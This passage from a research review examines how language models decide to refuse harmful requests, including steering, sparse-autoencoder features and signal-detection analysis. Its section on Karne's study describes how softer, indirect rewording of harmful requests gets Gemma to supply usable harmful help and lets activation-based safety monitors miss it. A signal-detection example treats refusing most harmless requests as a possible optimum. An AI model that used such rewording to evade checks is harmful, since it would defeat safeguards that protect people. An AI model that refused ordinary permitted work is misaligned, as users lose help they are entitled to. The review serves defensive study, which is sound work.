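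A more accurate judge may not remove the problem. Joad and colleagues used a trained classifier, WildGuard, which agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of the replies where the annotators agreed with each other, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Yet when they steered Llama with a direction built from features for incomplete requests, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 77% when they raised the steering strength from 1.0 to 1.2. With a direction for assistance with crimes, Llama at a strength of 1.2 refused 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones. The paper describes both refusal rates as rising steadily with strength, which these figures contradict. Degraded text is a likely cause, though the researchers did not test this.

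Token probabilities don't require a judge, but they can mislead in another way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering gets stronger, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, even for tokens that belong to the target concept. The steering strength at which the peak occurs varies by context. A researcher who tracks only the "I" of "I cannot" could therefore think refusal is declining while other refusal openings are becoming more likely. Adding up the probabilities of many refusal openings reduces this risk.

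### An experiment that would measure steepness

The decisive experiment would vary the harm reading of one prompt at a time within its natural range, for example between the 1st and 99th percentiles of readings for real requests. Researchers would sample many replies at each level at a temperature of 1, then fit k and t separately for each prompt. They could vary the reading by steering along the harm direction, which would isolate its effect, or by interpolating between a harmless and a harmful version of the same request, which would keep the whole activation more realistic but change other things about the request. If the two methods gave similar curves, the result would be much more convincing.

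Fifty replies at each level would be enough to easily distinguish a steepness of 1 from a steepness of 4. A steepness of 1 gives refusal rates of 38% half a unit below the threshold and 62% half a unit above it, while a steepness of 4 gives 12% and 88%. With 50 replies, the standard error of each rate is at most about seven percentage points. Testing 100 prompts at nine levels each, with 50 replies at each level, would take 45,000 replies, fewer than the 70,080 that *The Instability of Safety* collected.

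High values of k would show that refusal is abrupt. If the values of t also agreed across prompts, within measurement error, a single threshold on the harm reading would become much more credible. If k were high but t varied widely, refusal would begin abruptly at a different harm reading for each prompt, and the harm reading alone would not predict where.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a reasoning model's chain of thought can determine whether it refuses, so the averaging problem can reappear within a single prompt. A refusal rate of 50% could then be an average over chains that nearly always lead to refusal and chains that almost never do. Researchers would therefore have to sample several chains for each prompt and several replies for each chain.

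## What a weakly active feature tells us

Suppose a feature for poisoning has a strength of 10 on a plain request for help poisoning someone, and 1 on another request. The weak activation could mean that the second request involves only slight harm, such as a prank that gives someone a stomach ache. It could mean that the request is ambiguous, with some evidence of a serious poisoning but not much. Or it could be noise. A model can ignore noise, and it can often answer a request that risks only slight harm. But answering is much more dangerous if a strength of 1 represents a one-in-ten chance of a murder.

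A threshold on the feature's strength treats slight harm and uncertain harm alike. The model's later layers may also have difficulty distinguishing them. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum in which each feature adds a fixed vector multiplied by its strength. A feature at a tenth of its full strength therefore adds a tenth of the same vector in both cases, and later layers would need information from other features to tell them apart.

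### How sparse autoencoders cut off small values

A sparse autoencoder computes a raw strength for each feature by multiplying the activation by a set of learned weights and adding a constant. It then applies a rule that sets most of these values to zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest values at each token. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned cutoff to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The table applies the three rules to five features at one token.

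| Raw strength | ReLU | TopK with k = 3 | JumpReLU with a cutoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules can hide a weak signal. Under ReLU, the constant can act as a cutoff. If the weights give 0.4 and the constant is -0.5, the raw strength is -0.1 and the reported strength is zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that the penalty that keeps most features at zero during training also shrinks the remaining strengths. Under TopK, a feature's reported strength depends on what else is in the text. The feature at 0.9 in the table would drop to zero if one more feature had a strength of 1, so a weak harm feature could show up in a short request but be set to zero in a long, complicated one. *Agentic Large Language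 Models* (2026) describes JumpReLU features as nearly on-or-off, although their strength still varies above the cutoff.

An activation of zero can have other causes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. A general feature for weapons might then be zero on a request about nerve agents. Swain and Dutta (2026) found in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that other active features can also suppress a safety feature that the request would otherwise activate. The dictionary may also lack the right feature.

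Researchers can avoid the cutoff by reading the raw strengths, as Gao and colleagues did when they tested whether single features could identify known concepts, such as the sentiment of a text. But raw strengths contain more noise, because the directions of different features are not exactly perpendicular. If the harm feature and an unrelated feature have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.1, and the unrelated feature has a strength of 10, it adds about 1 to the harm feature's raw strength, which is as large as the weak signal in the poisoning example.

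Gao and colleagues found some evidence that many small values are noise of this kind. They used simple word patterns to explain features in GPT-2 small. The explanations accounted for a share of the features' activations more than 1.5 times as large with TopK as with ReLU, and were only slightly less precise. But simple word patterns could miss a faint signal of something as abstract as harm.

### What weak activations respond to

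Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked more directly at what weak activations mean. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of four features, they then had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations from 0 to 3 on how well the text matched the feature's description. The strongest activations matched the descriptions well, and the match worsened as activations weakened.

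Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was strongest on references to the bridge itself and weaker on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A weak activation there seems to mean that the text is about something related to the bridge, not that it might be about the bridge itself. If harm features work the same way, a feature for making bombs could be weakly active on a question about firework displays because the subjects are related, not because the model is unsure of the subject or detects a small amount of bomb-making.

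Templeton and colleagues don't claim this is the only explanation. Weak activations could also reflect low confidence, interference between features, flaws in the autoencoder, or slightly wrong feature descriptions. The last possibility is a real concern for harm features, since *The Pain Axis* (2026) found that features labelled "pain and suffering" in three open models often encoded something else. A researcher who sees a weak activation of a feature labelled "poisoning" should check the label before asking how much poisoning the activation represents.

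Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to have little meaning. Rounding them to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) removed activation strength altogether, making every feature either 0 or 1. They were concerned that many features are interpretable only when strongly active. For example, one feature responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activations, but to all sorts of text in the rest.

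Quirke and colleagues mainly tested this on SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model. They sampled 400 features, had a language model write an explanation of each from example texts, and measured how well the explanation could be used to identify other texts on which the feature was active. The test examples covered the full range of activation strengths, so features scored lower if their weak activations were meaningless. In every layer, on-or-off features scored at least as well as ordinary ones on average.

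The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues gave more weight to features that were active more often. Some on-or-off features were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. The most common one was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than a tenth. They suspect that the autoencoder had moved information from weak activations into these very common features.

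If so, weak activations contain information that the model uses, even though people can't easily interpret it. Replacing the original computation with the on-or-off features also made the language model's predictions worse. However, this replacement removes differences among strong activations as well as among weak ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline came from the weak ones.

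### What happens when researchers remove weak activations

Studying individual neurons avoids some of these problems. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer, so its strength comes from the model itself rather than from an approximation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation is about as sparse when described in neurons as in autoencoder features.

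Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. The figure depends partly on which weak activations are included, because neurons tend to respond weakly to related subjects. For example, one neuron is strongly active on the Titanic and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, much like the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Cammarata also notes that researchers define weak activations in different ways. An activation at a tenth of a neuron's maximum could still be in the upper half of that neuron's activations if most of them are very small.

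Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This makes it less likely that a weakly active neuron is adding a random mixture of concepts, but it doesn't show whether the one concept it adds is strong enough to matter.

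In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's prediction error on text rose by only 2.9%. They also found that stronger activations had more influence on the model and were easier to describe precisely.

Other models seem to depend more on their weaker activations. In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons at each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest has many more neurons, so its share came to about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept leaves out a block of neurons that is always on.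 When inneratom-ai included that block, the share rose to about 18%.

Average error over ordinary text is also a poor measure of how weak features affect refusal. If weak harm features mattered for one request in a thousand, removing them could completely change the model's response to that request and still barely change the average error. A better test would be to remove weak activations on harmful requests near the refusal threshold and count refusals.

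Weak signals can also add up. Suppose 25 features each separate harmful from harmless requests by 0.4 standard deviations, and their noise is independent. Their sum separates the two groups by 0.4 × √25 = 2 standard deviations, enough to classify most requests correctly. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma-3-4B, where a single direction separated posts about self-harm from other posts poorly, but a classifier that used the whole activation separated them well. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that a few well-chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a trained classifier. A weak reading on one feature therefore doesn't mean the model has little information about the harm.

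### Weak harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues measured weak harm features in a case where the harm was serious and Haiku began to answer, the disguised request about making a bomb. They compared the features' strength during Haiku's reply with their strength on a plain version of the request, which Haiku refused.

When the reply first named the subject, two features that seemed related to harmful requests or refusal were active at about 30% and 10% of their level on the plain request. Haiku did not refuse there. At the chat-format tokens just before the reply, where researchers often measure refusal, two related features were at only about 2% of their plain-request level, and a third, less specific to refusal, was at 30%.

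Lindsey and colleagues explain the weak activation by saying that Haiku had not yet connected the subject with the act of making something, and the steering results described earlier support this. If so, the harm features were weak because the model had recognised only part of what makes the request harmful, not because it had assessed the whole request and found a harmful meaning unlikely. The weak activation probably wasn't noise, and it didn't mean the harm was slight, since the request was just as dangerous as the plain version.

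A few words later, Haiku had stated in its reply what it was about to explain. Two specific bomb-making features then reached about 80% of their plain-request level, but the chance of a refusal at that point was still only about 5%. Haiku refused later, after giving some harmful information. The two features at 80% were different from the ones at 30% and 10%, so the figures don't show a single feature growing stronger.

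If the strength of the specific features alone determined refusal, the threshold would have to lie above 80% of the plain-request level. If Haiku refuses the plain request 95% of the time, the chance of refusal would have to climb from 5% to 95% over the last fifth of the range. A simpler account is that the tendency to refuse was competing with the tendency to finish the explanation, which Lindsey and colleagues found was stronger at that point. But slightly different versions of the request produced a high chance of refusal there, so Haiku may have been close to the threshold.

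The tenfold increase that could make Haiku refuse at once took the feature to roughly eight times its level on the plain request, so it does not show how strong a specific feature needs to be. Lindsey and colleagues also did not report raising the two weak features from 30% and 10% to their full strength. Raising them in small steps and recording the chance of refusal at each step would show whether Haiku kept answering because they were weak.

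### Weak features that suppress an admission of ignorance

In another case from the same study, weak features do seem to have changed the response. Features that lead Haiku to say it can't answer are active by default in conversations with a user. "Known answer" features suppress these default features when Haiku recognises a person or subject. Haiku answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says that it doesn't know when asked about an invented name.

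Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan question were active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Weak activation had apparently been enough to prevent Haiku from declining. For a less well-known researcher, the "known answer" features were inactive and Haiku said it could not name a paper. When the researchers activated these features, Haiku invented an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation.

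The weak features may be only part of the cause. Lindsey and colleagues generally had to use changes much larger than the features' natural strengths, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also describe their case studies as existence proofs. A few prompts on one model can show that weak features sometimes affect a response, but not how often they do, or whether a harm feature at 30% usually leads to an answer.

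The different outcomes may depend on how far the model already is from a threshold. Suppose Haiku admits ignorance when its "can't answer" reading is above 2, and the default reading for a question is 2.2. A "known answer" feature that subtracts 0.3 lowers the reading to 1.9, so Haiku answers. Now suppose Haiku refuses a request when its refusal reading reaches 2, and the reading starts at 0.5. A harm feature that adds 0.3 raises it to only 0.8, so Haiku still answers. If other features had already raised the reading to 1.8, the same harm feature would bring it to 2.1 and Haiku would refuse.

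## Whether requests that read as mildly harmful get dangerous answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether models answer dangerous requests that get low harm readings. Karne varied the explicitness of harmful requests, meaning how plainly each request states its aim, while keeping the aim fixed. Every version of a request asks for the same help, so a consistent difference in the harm reading or the response should come from the wording.

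### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each had an indirect version that implied its aim, a direct version that stated it plainly, and a blunt version that stated it without softening. One version was the original request, and the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Opus 5 and a second model then checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and that each was more explicit than the last.

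Gemma-4-31B, an open chat model from Google, replied eight times to each version at a temperature of 1. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help, and as refused otherwise. The harm readings come from the last token of the request. They measure how far a request lies above harmless ones, in standard deviations across 10,000 ordinary requests.

| Wording | Requests answered | Harm reading if answered | Harm reading if refused |
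|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 of 647 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Direct | 71 of 647 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Blunt | 12 of 647 | +1.5 | +4.9 |

At every level, answered requests had much lower harm readings than refused ones, as expected if refusal depends on a threshold. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482 requests in indirect form and 27 in blunt form, so the effect of wording is not limited to Gemma. But Karne took harm readings only from Gemma.

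The counting rule makes Gemma seem more likely to answer than it is in a single conversation. A model that refuses a request 92% of the time has about a 51% chance of refusing it eight times in a row. So Gemma may usually refuse some of the 340 requests.

Comparing different wordings of the same request gives better evidence, because the subject stays the same. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a less explicit form, and their harm readings fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the two. The group averages imply that readings for the other 303 requests fell by only about 1.5 standard deviations between the blunt and indirect forms. So Gemma was more likely to start answering a request when the new wording lowered its harm reading a lot.

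### How closely refusal follows the reading

Karne reports what share of the answered indirect requests, and what share of the refused ones, had harm readings above each of several levels. These shares let us estimate how often Gemma refused within each range.

| Harm reading | Indirect requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.1 | 213 | 20% |
| 1.1 to 2.1 | 150 | 41% |
| 2.1 to 3.4 | 131 | 59% |
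| Above 3.4 | 153 | 82% |

Refusal becomes gradually more common as the reading rises. The middle two rows imply a steepness of only about 0.6 per standard deviation. This average can't show whether refusal is gradual for a single request, but it is evidence against a sharp threshold shared by all requests, unless the reading is a very noisy measure of harm.

A monitor could reasonably use 2.1 as its threshold, since only 1% of ordinary requests exceed it. About 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered were above this threshold, and about 34% of those it refused were below it. The threshold would therefore correctly predict Gemma's response to about seven in ten indirect requests.

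Partial activation also explains fewer of the dangerous answers than the averages suggest. Half of the answered indirect requests had readings below 1.1, as did 90% of ordinary requests. The harm in those indirect requests barely registered, so they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary requests at any threshold. Another 42% had readings between 1.1 and 3.4, which count as partial activation here. Gemma answered the remaining 8% despite readings above 3.4, which hardly any ordinary requests reach.

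Wording also seems to affect refusal in ways that the harm reading doesn't capture. Gemma refused 82% of the indirect requests with readings above 3.4, but it refused 89% of all direct requests, even though their average reading was only 3.6 and many must have been lower. Gemma therefore probably refused direct requests more often than indirect requests with the same reading, which is inconsistent with a strict threshold. Measurement error could explain some of this difference, because indirect requests with unusually high measured readings tend to have somewhat lower true readings.

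### Whether indirect requests are simply milder

If the indirect versions asked for something less harmful, Gemma would be right to answer more of them. Karne tested this by grading each answer against the original request instead of the version given to Gemma. For 297 of the 344 requests that went from refused to answered, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also judged 200 of the answers. One found that 194 provided what the original request asked for in a usable form, and the other found this for all 198 that they rated. These ratings measure usefulness, not how much damage the answers could do.

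Gemma also answered indirect requests about serious subjects, including 52% of those about violence and weapons, close to the overall rate of 53%. Rates ranged from 37% for sexual content to 69% for fraud and other non-violent crime. But the experiment provides little evidence about some of the most serious requests, because Karne excluded 29 of them, mostly about biology, after the model that wrote the versions declined to work on them.

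The comparison depends on the three versions making the same request. Opus 5 checked its own rewriting, which is a weakness, but two human annotators also checked a sample of 100 sets. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they did in every set. The annotators picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The contrast between indirect requests and the rest is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt ones.

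Length doesn't explain the results. The indirect versions were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, but the direct versions were shorter than the blunt ones (a median of 20 tokens, compared with 32) and still had lower harm readings.

Two versions of a request can ask for the same help but reveal different things about the person asking. Suppose 90% of the people who would send the blunt version mean harm, compared with 30% of those who would send the indirect version. A lower harm reading for the indirect version would then be a reasonable estimate of the user's intentions. But the answer would be just as useful to the 30% who mean harm, and a model that refuses only above a fixed reading would give it to them.

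Refusal may also depend only weakly on how severe a request is. When Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3 requests with harmful intent at four increasing levels of severity, the model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them. This is weak evidence, because a 17% rate could be a single refusal among six requests.

### Whether the low reading causes the answer

Indirect wording could lower the harm reading and also make Gemma more willing to answer, without the lower reading causing that willingness. One test would be to raise the harm reading inside Gemma without changing the text of an indirect request, then check whether Gemma starts to refuse. Karne did not steer Gemma. The steering experiment used Qwen3Guard, a separate classifier that labels requests as safe or unsafe but does not answer them.

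For half of the requests, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's activations differed between the indirect and blunt versions, and averaged the differences. Karne then added half of this average difference to the activations for the indirect versions of the remaining requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 91%, compared with 28% after a random change of the same size. Shifting the activations that distinguish blunt from indirect wording can therefore change the guard's verdict by itself.

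To test whether the push had this effect by raising the harm reading, Karne removed the harm direction from it. The guard then flagged 57%, so about half of the increase remained, even though the harm reading rose by only 0.2 standard deviations. This guard therefore does not seem to apply a threshold to a single harm reading. However, removing one direction could leave some information about harm in others.

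A push derived from 450 harmless requests, written at the same three levels of bluntness, raised the guard's harm reading by 2.5 standard deviations and the share flagged to 70%, even though it contained no information about harmful aims. The direction that researchers would call harm therefore partly measures bluntness, at least in this guard. If the same is true of Gemma, part of the gap between its harm readings for blunt and indirect requests comes from the wording rather than from how harmful the model judges the requests to be.

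The steering results in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, supply part of the missing evidence by showing that raising a harm reading can cause refusal in some chat models. To explain Karne's results, a fall in perceived harm must also make refusal less likely. Reblitz-Richardson tested both directions in Llama-3.1-8B with 36 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At layer 16, copying activations from the harmful request into the harmless one raised the refusal reading, but copying from harmless to harmful had no consistent effect. Copying from harmless to harmful did lower the refusal reading in earlier layers, so Llama's refusal seems to be determined before layer 16. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, copying in either direction changed the refusal reading as expected. These results make it plausible that perceived harm helps cause refusal, though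 they concern the refusal reading and not the replies themselves.

### Alarming words and stated aims

A request can sound harmful because it states a harmful aim or because it contains alarming words. Karne's levels roughly separate the two, since the direct version states the aim in neutral language and the blunt version adds charged vocabulary. The number of answered requests fell from 340 to 71 when the aim became plain, and from 71 to 12 when the language became charged. The average harm reading rose by about 1.5 standard deviations at the first step and 1.2 at the second. Both the aim and the wording seem to matter, but how much each contributes is uncertain because the annotators had trouble telling direct versions from blunt ones.

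Experiments on single words separate the two better. *Which Words a Model Fears* added one unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that eight open models had all answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, although the request had not otherwise changed. In Qwen3.5-4B, they rose even for requests where the model could pick out the unrelated word when asked in a separate chat. But the models may still have treated the word as relevant while replying. When alarming words made Qwen3.5-4B refuse harmless requests, nearly 99% of the refusals addressed the word as part of what the user wanted.

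The researchers also replaced the word that named the harm with a neutral synonym, which lowered refusal of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points. They could find no neutral word with the same meaning for about a quarter of the requests, so a request's wording can't always be separated from its aim. Deleting a whole phrase lowered refusal by 17 to 36 points, but this changed what was being requested as well as the tone, and they tried it on only 23 prompts.

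However, replacing one word with a synonym did not produce many more dangerous answers. The measured harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04, whereas in Karne's experiment, most of the requests that changed outcome got a harmful answer. One explanation is that alarming words mainly affect whether a reply is worded as a refusal, while a plainly stated aim has more effect on whether the model helps. The two experiments used different models and judges, so this comparison is only suggestive.

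Alarming words can also cause models to refuse requests with a protective aim. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security terms associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about one request in twenty contained such terms, so the 30.5% figure comes from perhaps 120 conversations.

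By contrast, Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that harmful requests had the same harm score (0.98) in a 1.5-billion-parameter model whether or not they contained alarming words, and that the model refused all of them. However, the comparison used different existing requests, and refusal could not rise because it was already at 100%.

The examples researchers use to build a harm reading partly determine what it measures. For *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on models' activations to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, and the classifiers were nearly always right on requests from the same datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these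 requests harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the innocent requests, the error rate fell to between 0% and 17%.

The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. They had evidently learned to detect typical phrasing and vocabulary along with harm, or instead of it. The models themselves may still contain subtler information about harm, because a classifier trained on easy contrasts can tell them apart without using it.

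Tests using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones suggest that models compute something beyond surface cues. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested classifiers at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The classifiers were best at separating harmful requests from obviously different harmless ones in early to middle layers, and from similar-looking harmless ones considerably later. We would expect this if working out what a request means takes more computation than registering its vocabulary. A harm direction built only from obviously different requests could therefore miss some of the information the model computes about an indirect request.

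Harm can also be spread over several requests that each look harmless, as *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes for tasks given to AI agents. A low reading on each request therefore doesn't guarantee that the requests are safe together.

### Training a guard to ignore explicitness

Monitors that use the same signal as the model tend to miss the requests that the model answers. Karne tried to fix this by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and testing it on the rest, which included 105 that Gemma had answered in indirect form. The table gives the share of those 105 that the guard flagged (its recall) and its false alarm rates on two kinds of harmless text. The second kind contains alarming words used in an innocent sense, as in a question about how to kill a computer process.

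| Training data | Recall | False alarms, indirect harmless text | False alarms, harmless text with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | .24 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | .42 | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | .98 | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | .89 | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | .88 | 1.1% | 4.8% |

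A guard trained on harmful requests at all three levels caught nearly everything, but it also learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. When Karne added harmless requests at the same three levels, phrasing no longer distinguished the two groups. False alarms on indirect text fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at .89. The same model wrote both the harmful and the harmless versions, so the guard could not have succeeded just by recognising that model's style.

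The improvement came from training the guard to be more sensitive to harm in indirect requests, not from lowering its threshold. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of the 10,000 ordinary requests. Without extra training, the guard's recall reached only .68 at a threshold that flagged 10% of them.

Training seems to have done this by strengthening the harm reading inside the guard. Before training, 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered had a higher reading than 99% of ordinary requests. After training on harmful and harmless requests at all levels, 95% did. The gap in readings between requests that Gemma had refused and those it had answered shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because they include the requests used in training.

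The main drawback is that the false alarm rate on harmless text with alarming words rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Training on the original wording alone produced even more false alarms, so the indirect phrasing did not cause the rise. Ordinary harmless requests rarely contain such words, so nearly all the training examples that did were labelled unsafe. Adding harmless requests with these words, along with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, cut the rate to 4.8%.

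Karne also tried a seemingly similar remedy, adding 1,350 safe requests that resemble harmful ones from an over-refusal benchmark, but it worked badly. When the harmful training requests were only in their original wording, recall fell from .42 to .04. When both the harmful and safe requests included all three levels, recall held up on Karne's own test requests, but average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests fell from .55 to .44, the same as before any training. Many of the added requests were indirect and touched on harmful subjects, so the guard learned to associate that style with safety.

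The training also worked on a second guard, Llama Guard 3, where recall reached .91. But false alarms on harmless text with alarming words were a bigger problem than with the first guard. They rose to 30%, and the extra requests and penalty reduced them only to 13%.

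## Whether the refusal threshold moves with context

If a model applies a fixed threshold to its harm reading, a request should have the same chance of refusal in any context. Researchers test this by changing only the context, such as the instructions before the request or an unrelated picture attached to it. If the refusal rate rises, the threshold may have fallen, or the model may have become better at recognising harm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between these explanations.

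### Sensitivity and criterion

The method starts from two refusal rates. H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. They give a sensitivity, d', and a criterion, c:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about -1.

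The theory assumes that the readings for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the model refuses every request whose reading is above a threshold. d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds. Both measures describe sets of requests, unlike the logistic formula, which applies to a single request.

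The table shows how the criterion trades missed harm (harmful requests that the model answers) against over-refusal at two levels of sensitivity.

| Criterion c | Missed harm, d' = 2 | Over-refusal, d' = 2 | Missed harm, d' = 3 | Over-refusal, d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 16% | 2% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 7% | 7% |
| -0.5 | 7% | 31% | 2% | 16% |
| -1 | 2% | 50% | 1% | 31% |

Only higher sensitivity reduces both missed harm and over-refusal. Lowering c makes the model stricter, and each further reduction prevents less missed harm for every point of over-refusal it adds. At a sensitivity of 2, lowering c from 0.5 to 0 prevents 15 points of missed harm and adds 9 points of over-refusal, while lowering it from -0.5 to -1 prevents less than 5 and adds 19.

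The best criterion depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is. In the theory, it is ln(b)/d', where d' is the model's sensitivity and b is the number of harmless requests per harmful one, divided by the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one dangerous answer. If 1% of requests are harmful and a dangerous answer is as bad as 99 needless refusals, b is 1 and the best criterion is 0. If a dangerous answer is instead as bad as 1,000 needless refusals and d' is 2, the best criterion is about -1.2, and the model should refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

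### A blank image

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested 17 open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tested five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. They sent each model 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a plain white image attached. None of the requests mentioned an image.

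The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. One of the stricter models was Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Input | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.287 | -0.253 | 1.54 | -0.52 |
| With blank image | 96.8% | 74.1% | 1.852 | 0.646 | 1.21 | -1.25 |

The criterion fell by 0.73 standard deviations. Out of every 100 requests of each kind, the model refused about 7 more harmful ones and 34 more harmless ones. Its sensitivity (d') also fell. If d' had stayed at 1.54 while harmless refusals rose to 74.1%, the model would have missed 1.4% of the harmful requests, but it missed 3.2%.

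In 14 of the 22 settings, refusal rates changed clearly for both kinds of request, and in all 14 the two rates rose or fell together. A moving threshold would produce this pattern, whereas a change in sensitivity alone would move them in opposite directions. But sensitivity stayed about the same in only 11 settings, falling in 8 and rising in 3, so a moving threshold is often only part of the explanation.

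The image's content made little difference. Across the settings, the effect of a single ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the blank image. Neutral text of the same length as the image did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two. They do not know why some models become stricter and others looser.

Shifts in the threshold matter most for requests near it, including those that only partly activate a harmful concept. Suppose the steepness is 4 and a request has a harm reading of 1.8. The model refuses it about 77% of the time if the threshold is 1.5, 31% if it is 2, and 6% if it is 2.5. It refuses a request with a reading of 4 more than 99% of the time in all three cases. So a partly activated concept may lead to a refusal in one context and an answer in another, and a safety test that uses only plainly harmful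 requests, or only one context, could easily miss the difference.

### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, or asking about unclear ones, each stated at three levels of clarity.

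The priority affected the criterion much more than the sensitivity. Its partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for sensitivity. The average criterion fell from 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. At a sensitivity of 2.4, this difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

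Clearer instructions also made models stricter. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones, and to 0.363 with prompts that also said what to do when unsure. Sensitivity stayed between 2.35 and 2.41 across these prompts but differed greatly between models. A developer can therefore use a system prompt to balance the two errors, but usually needs a better model to reduce both.

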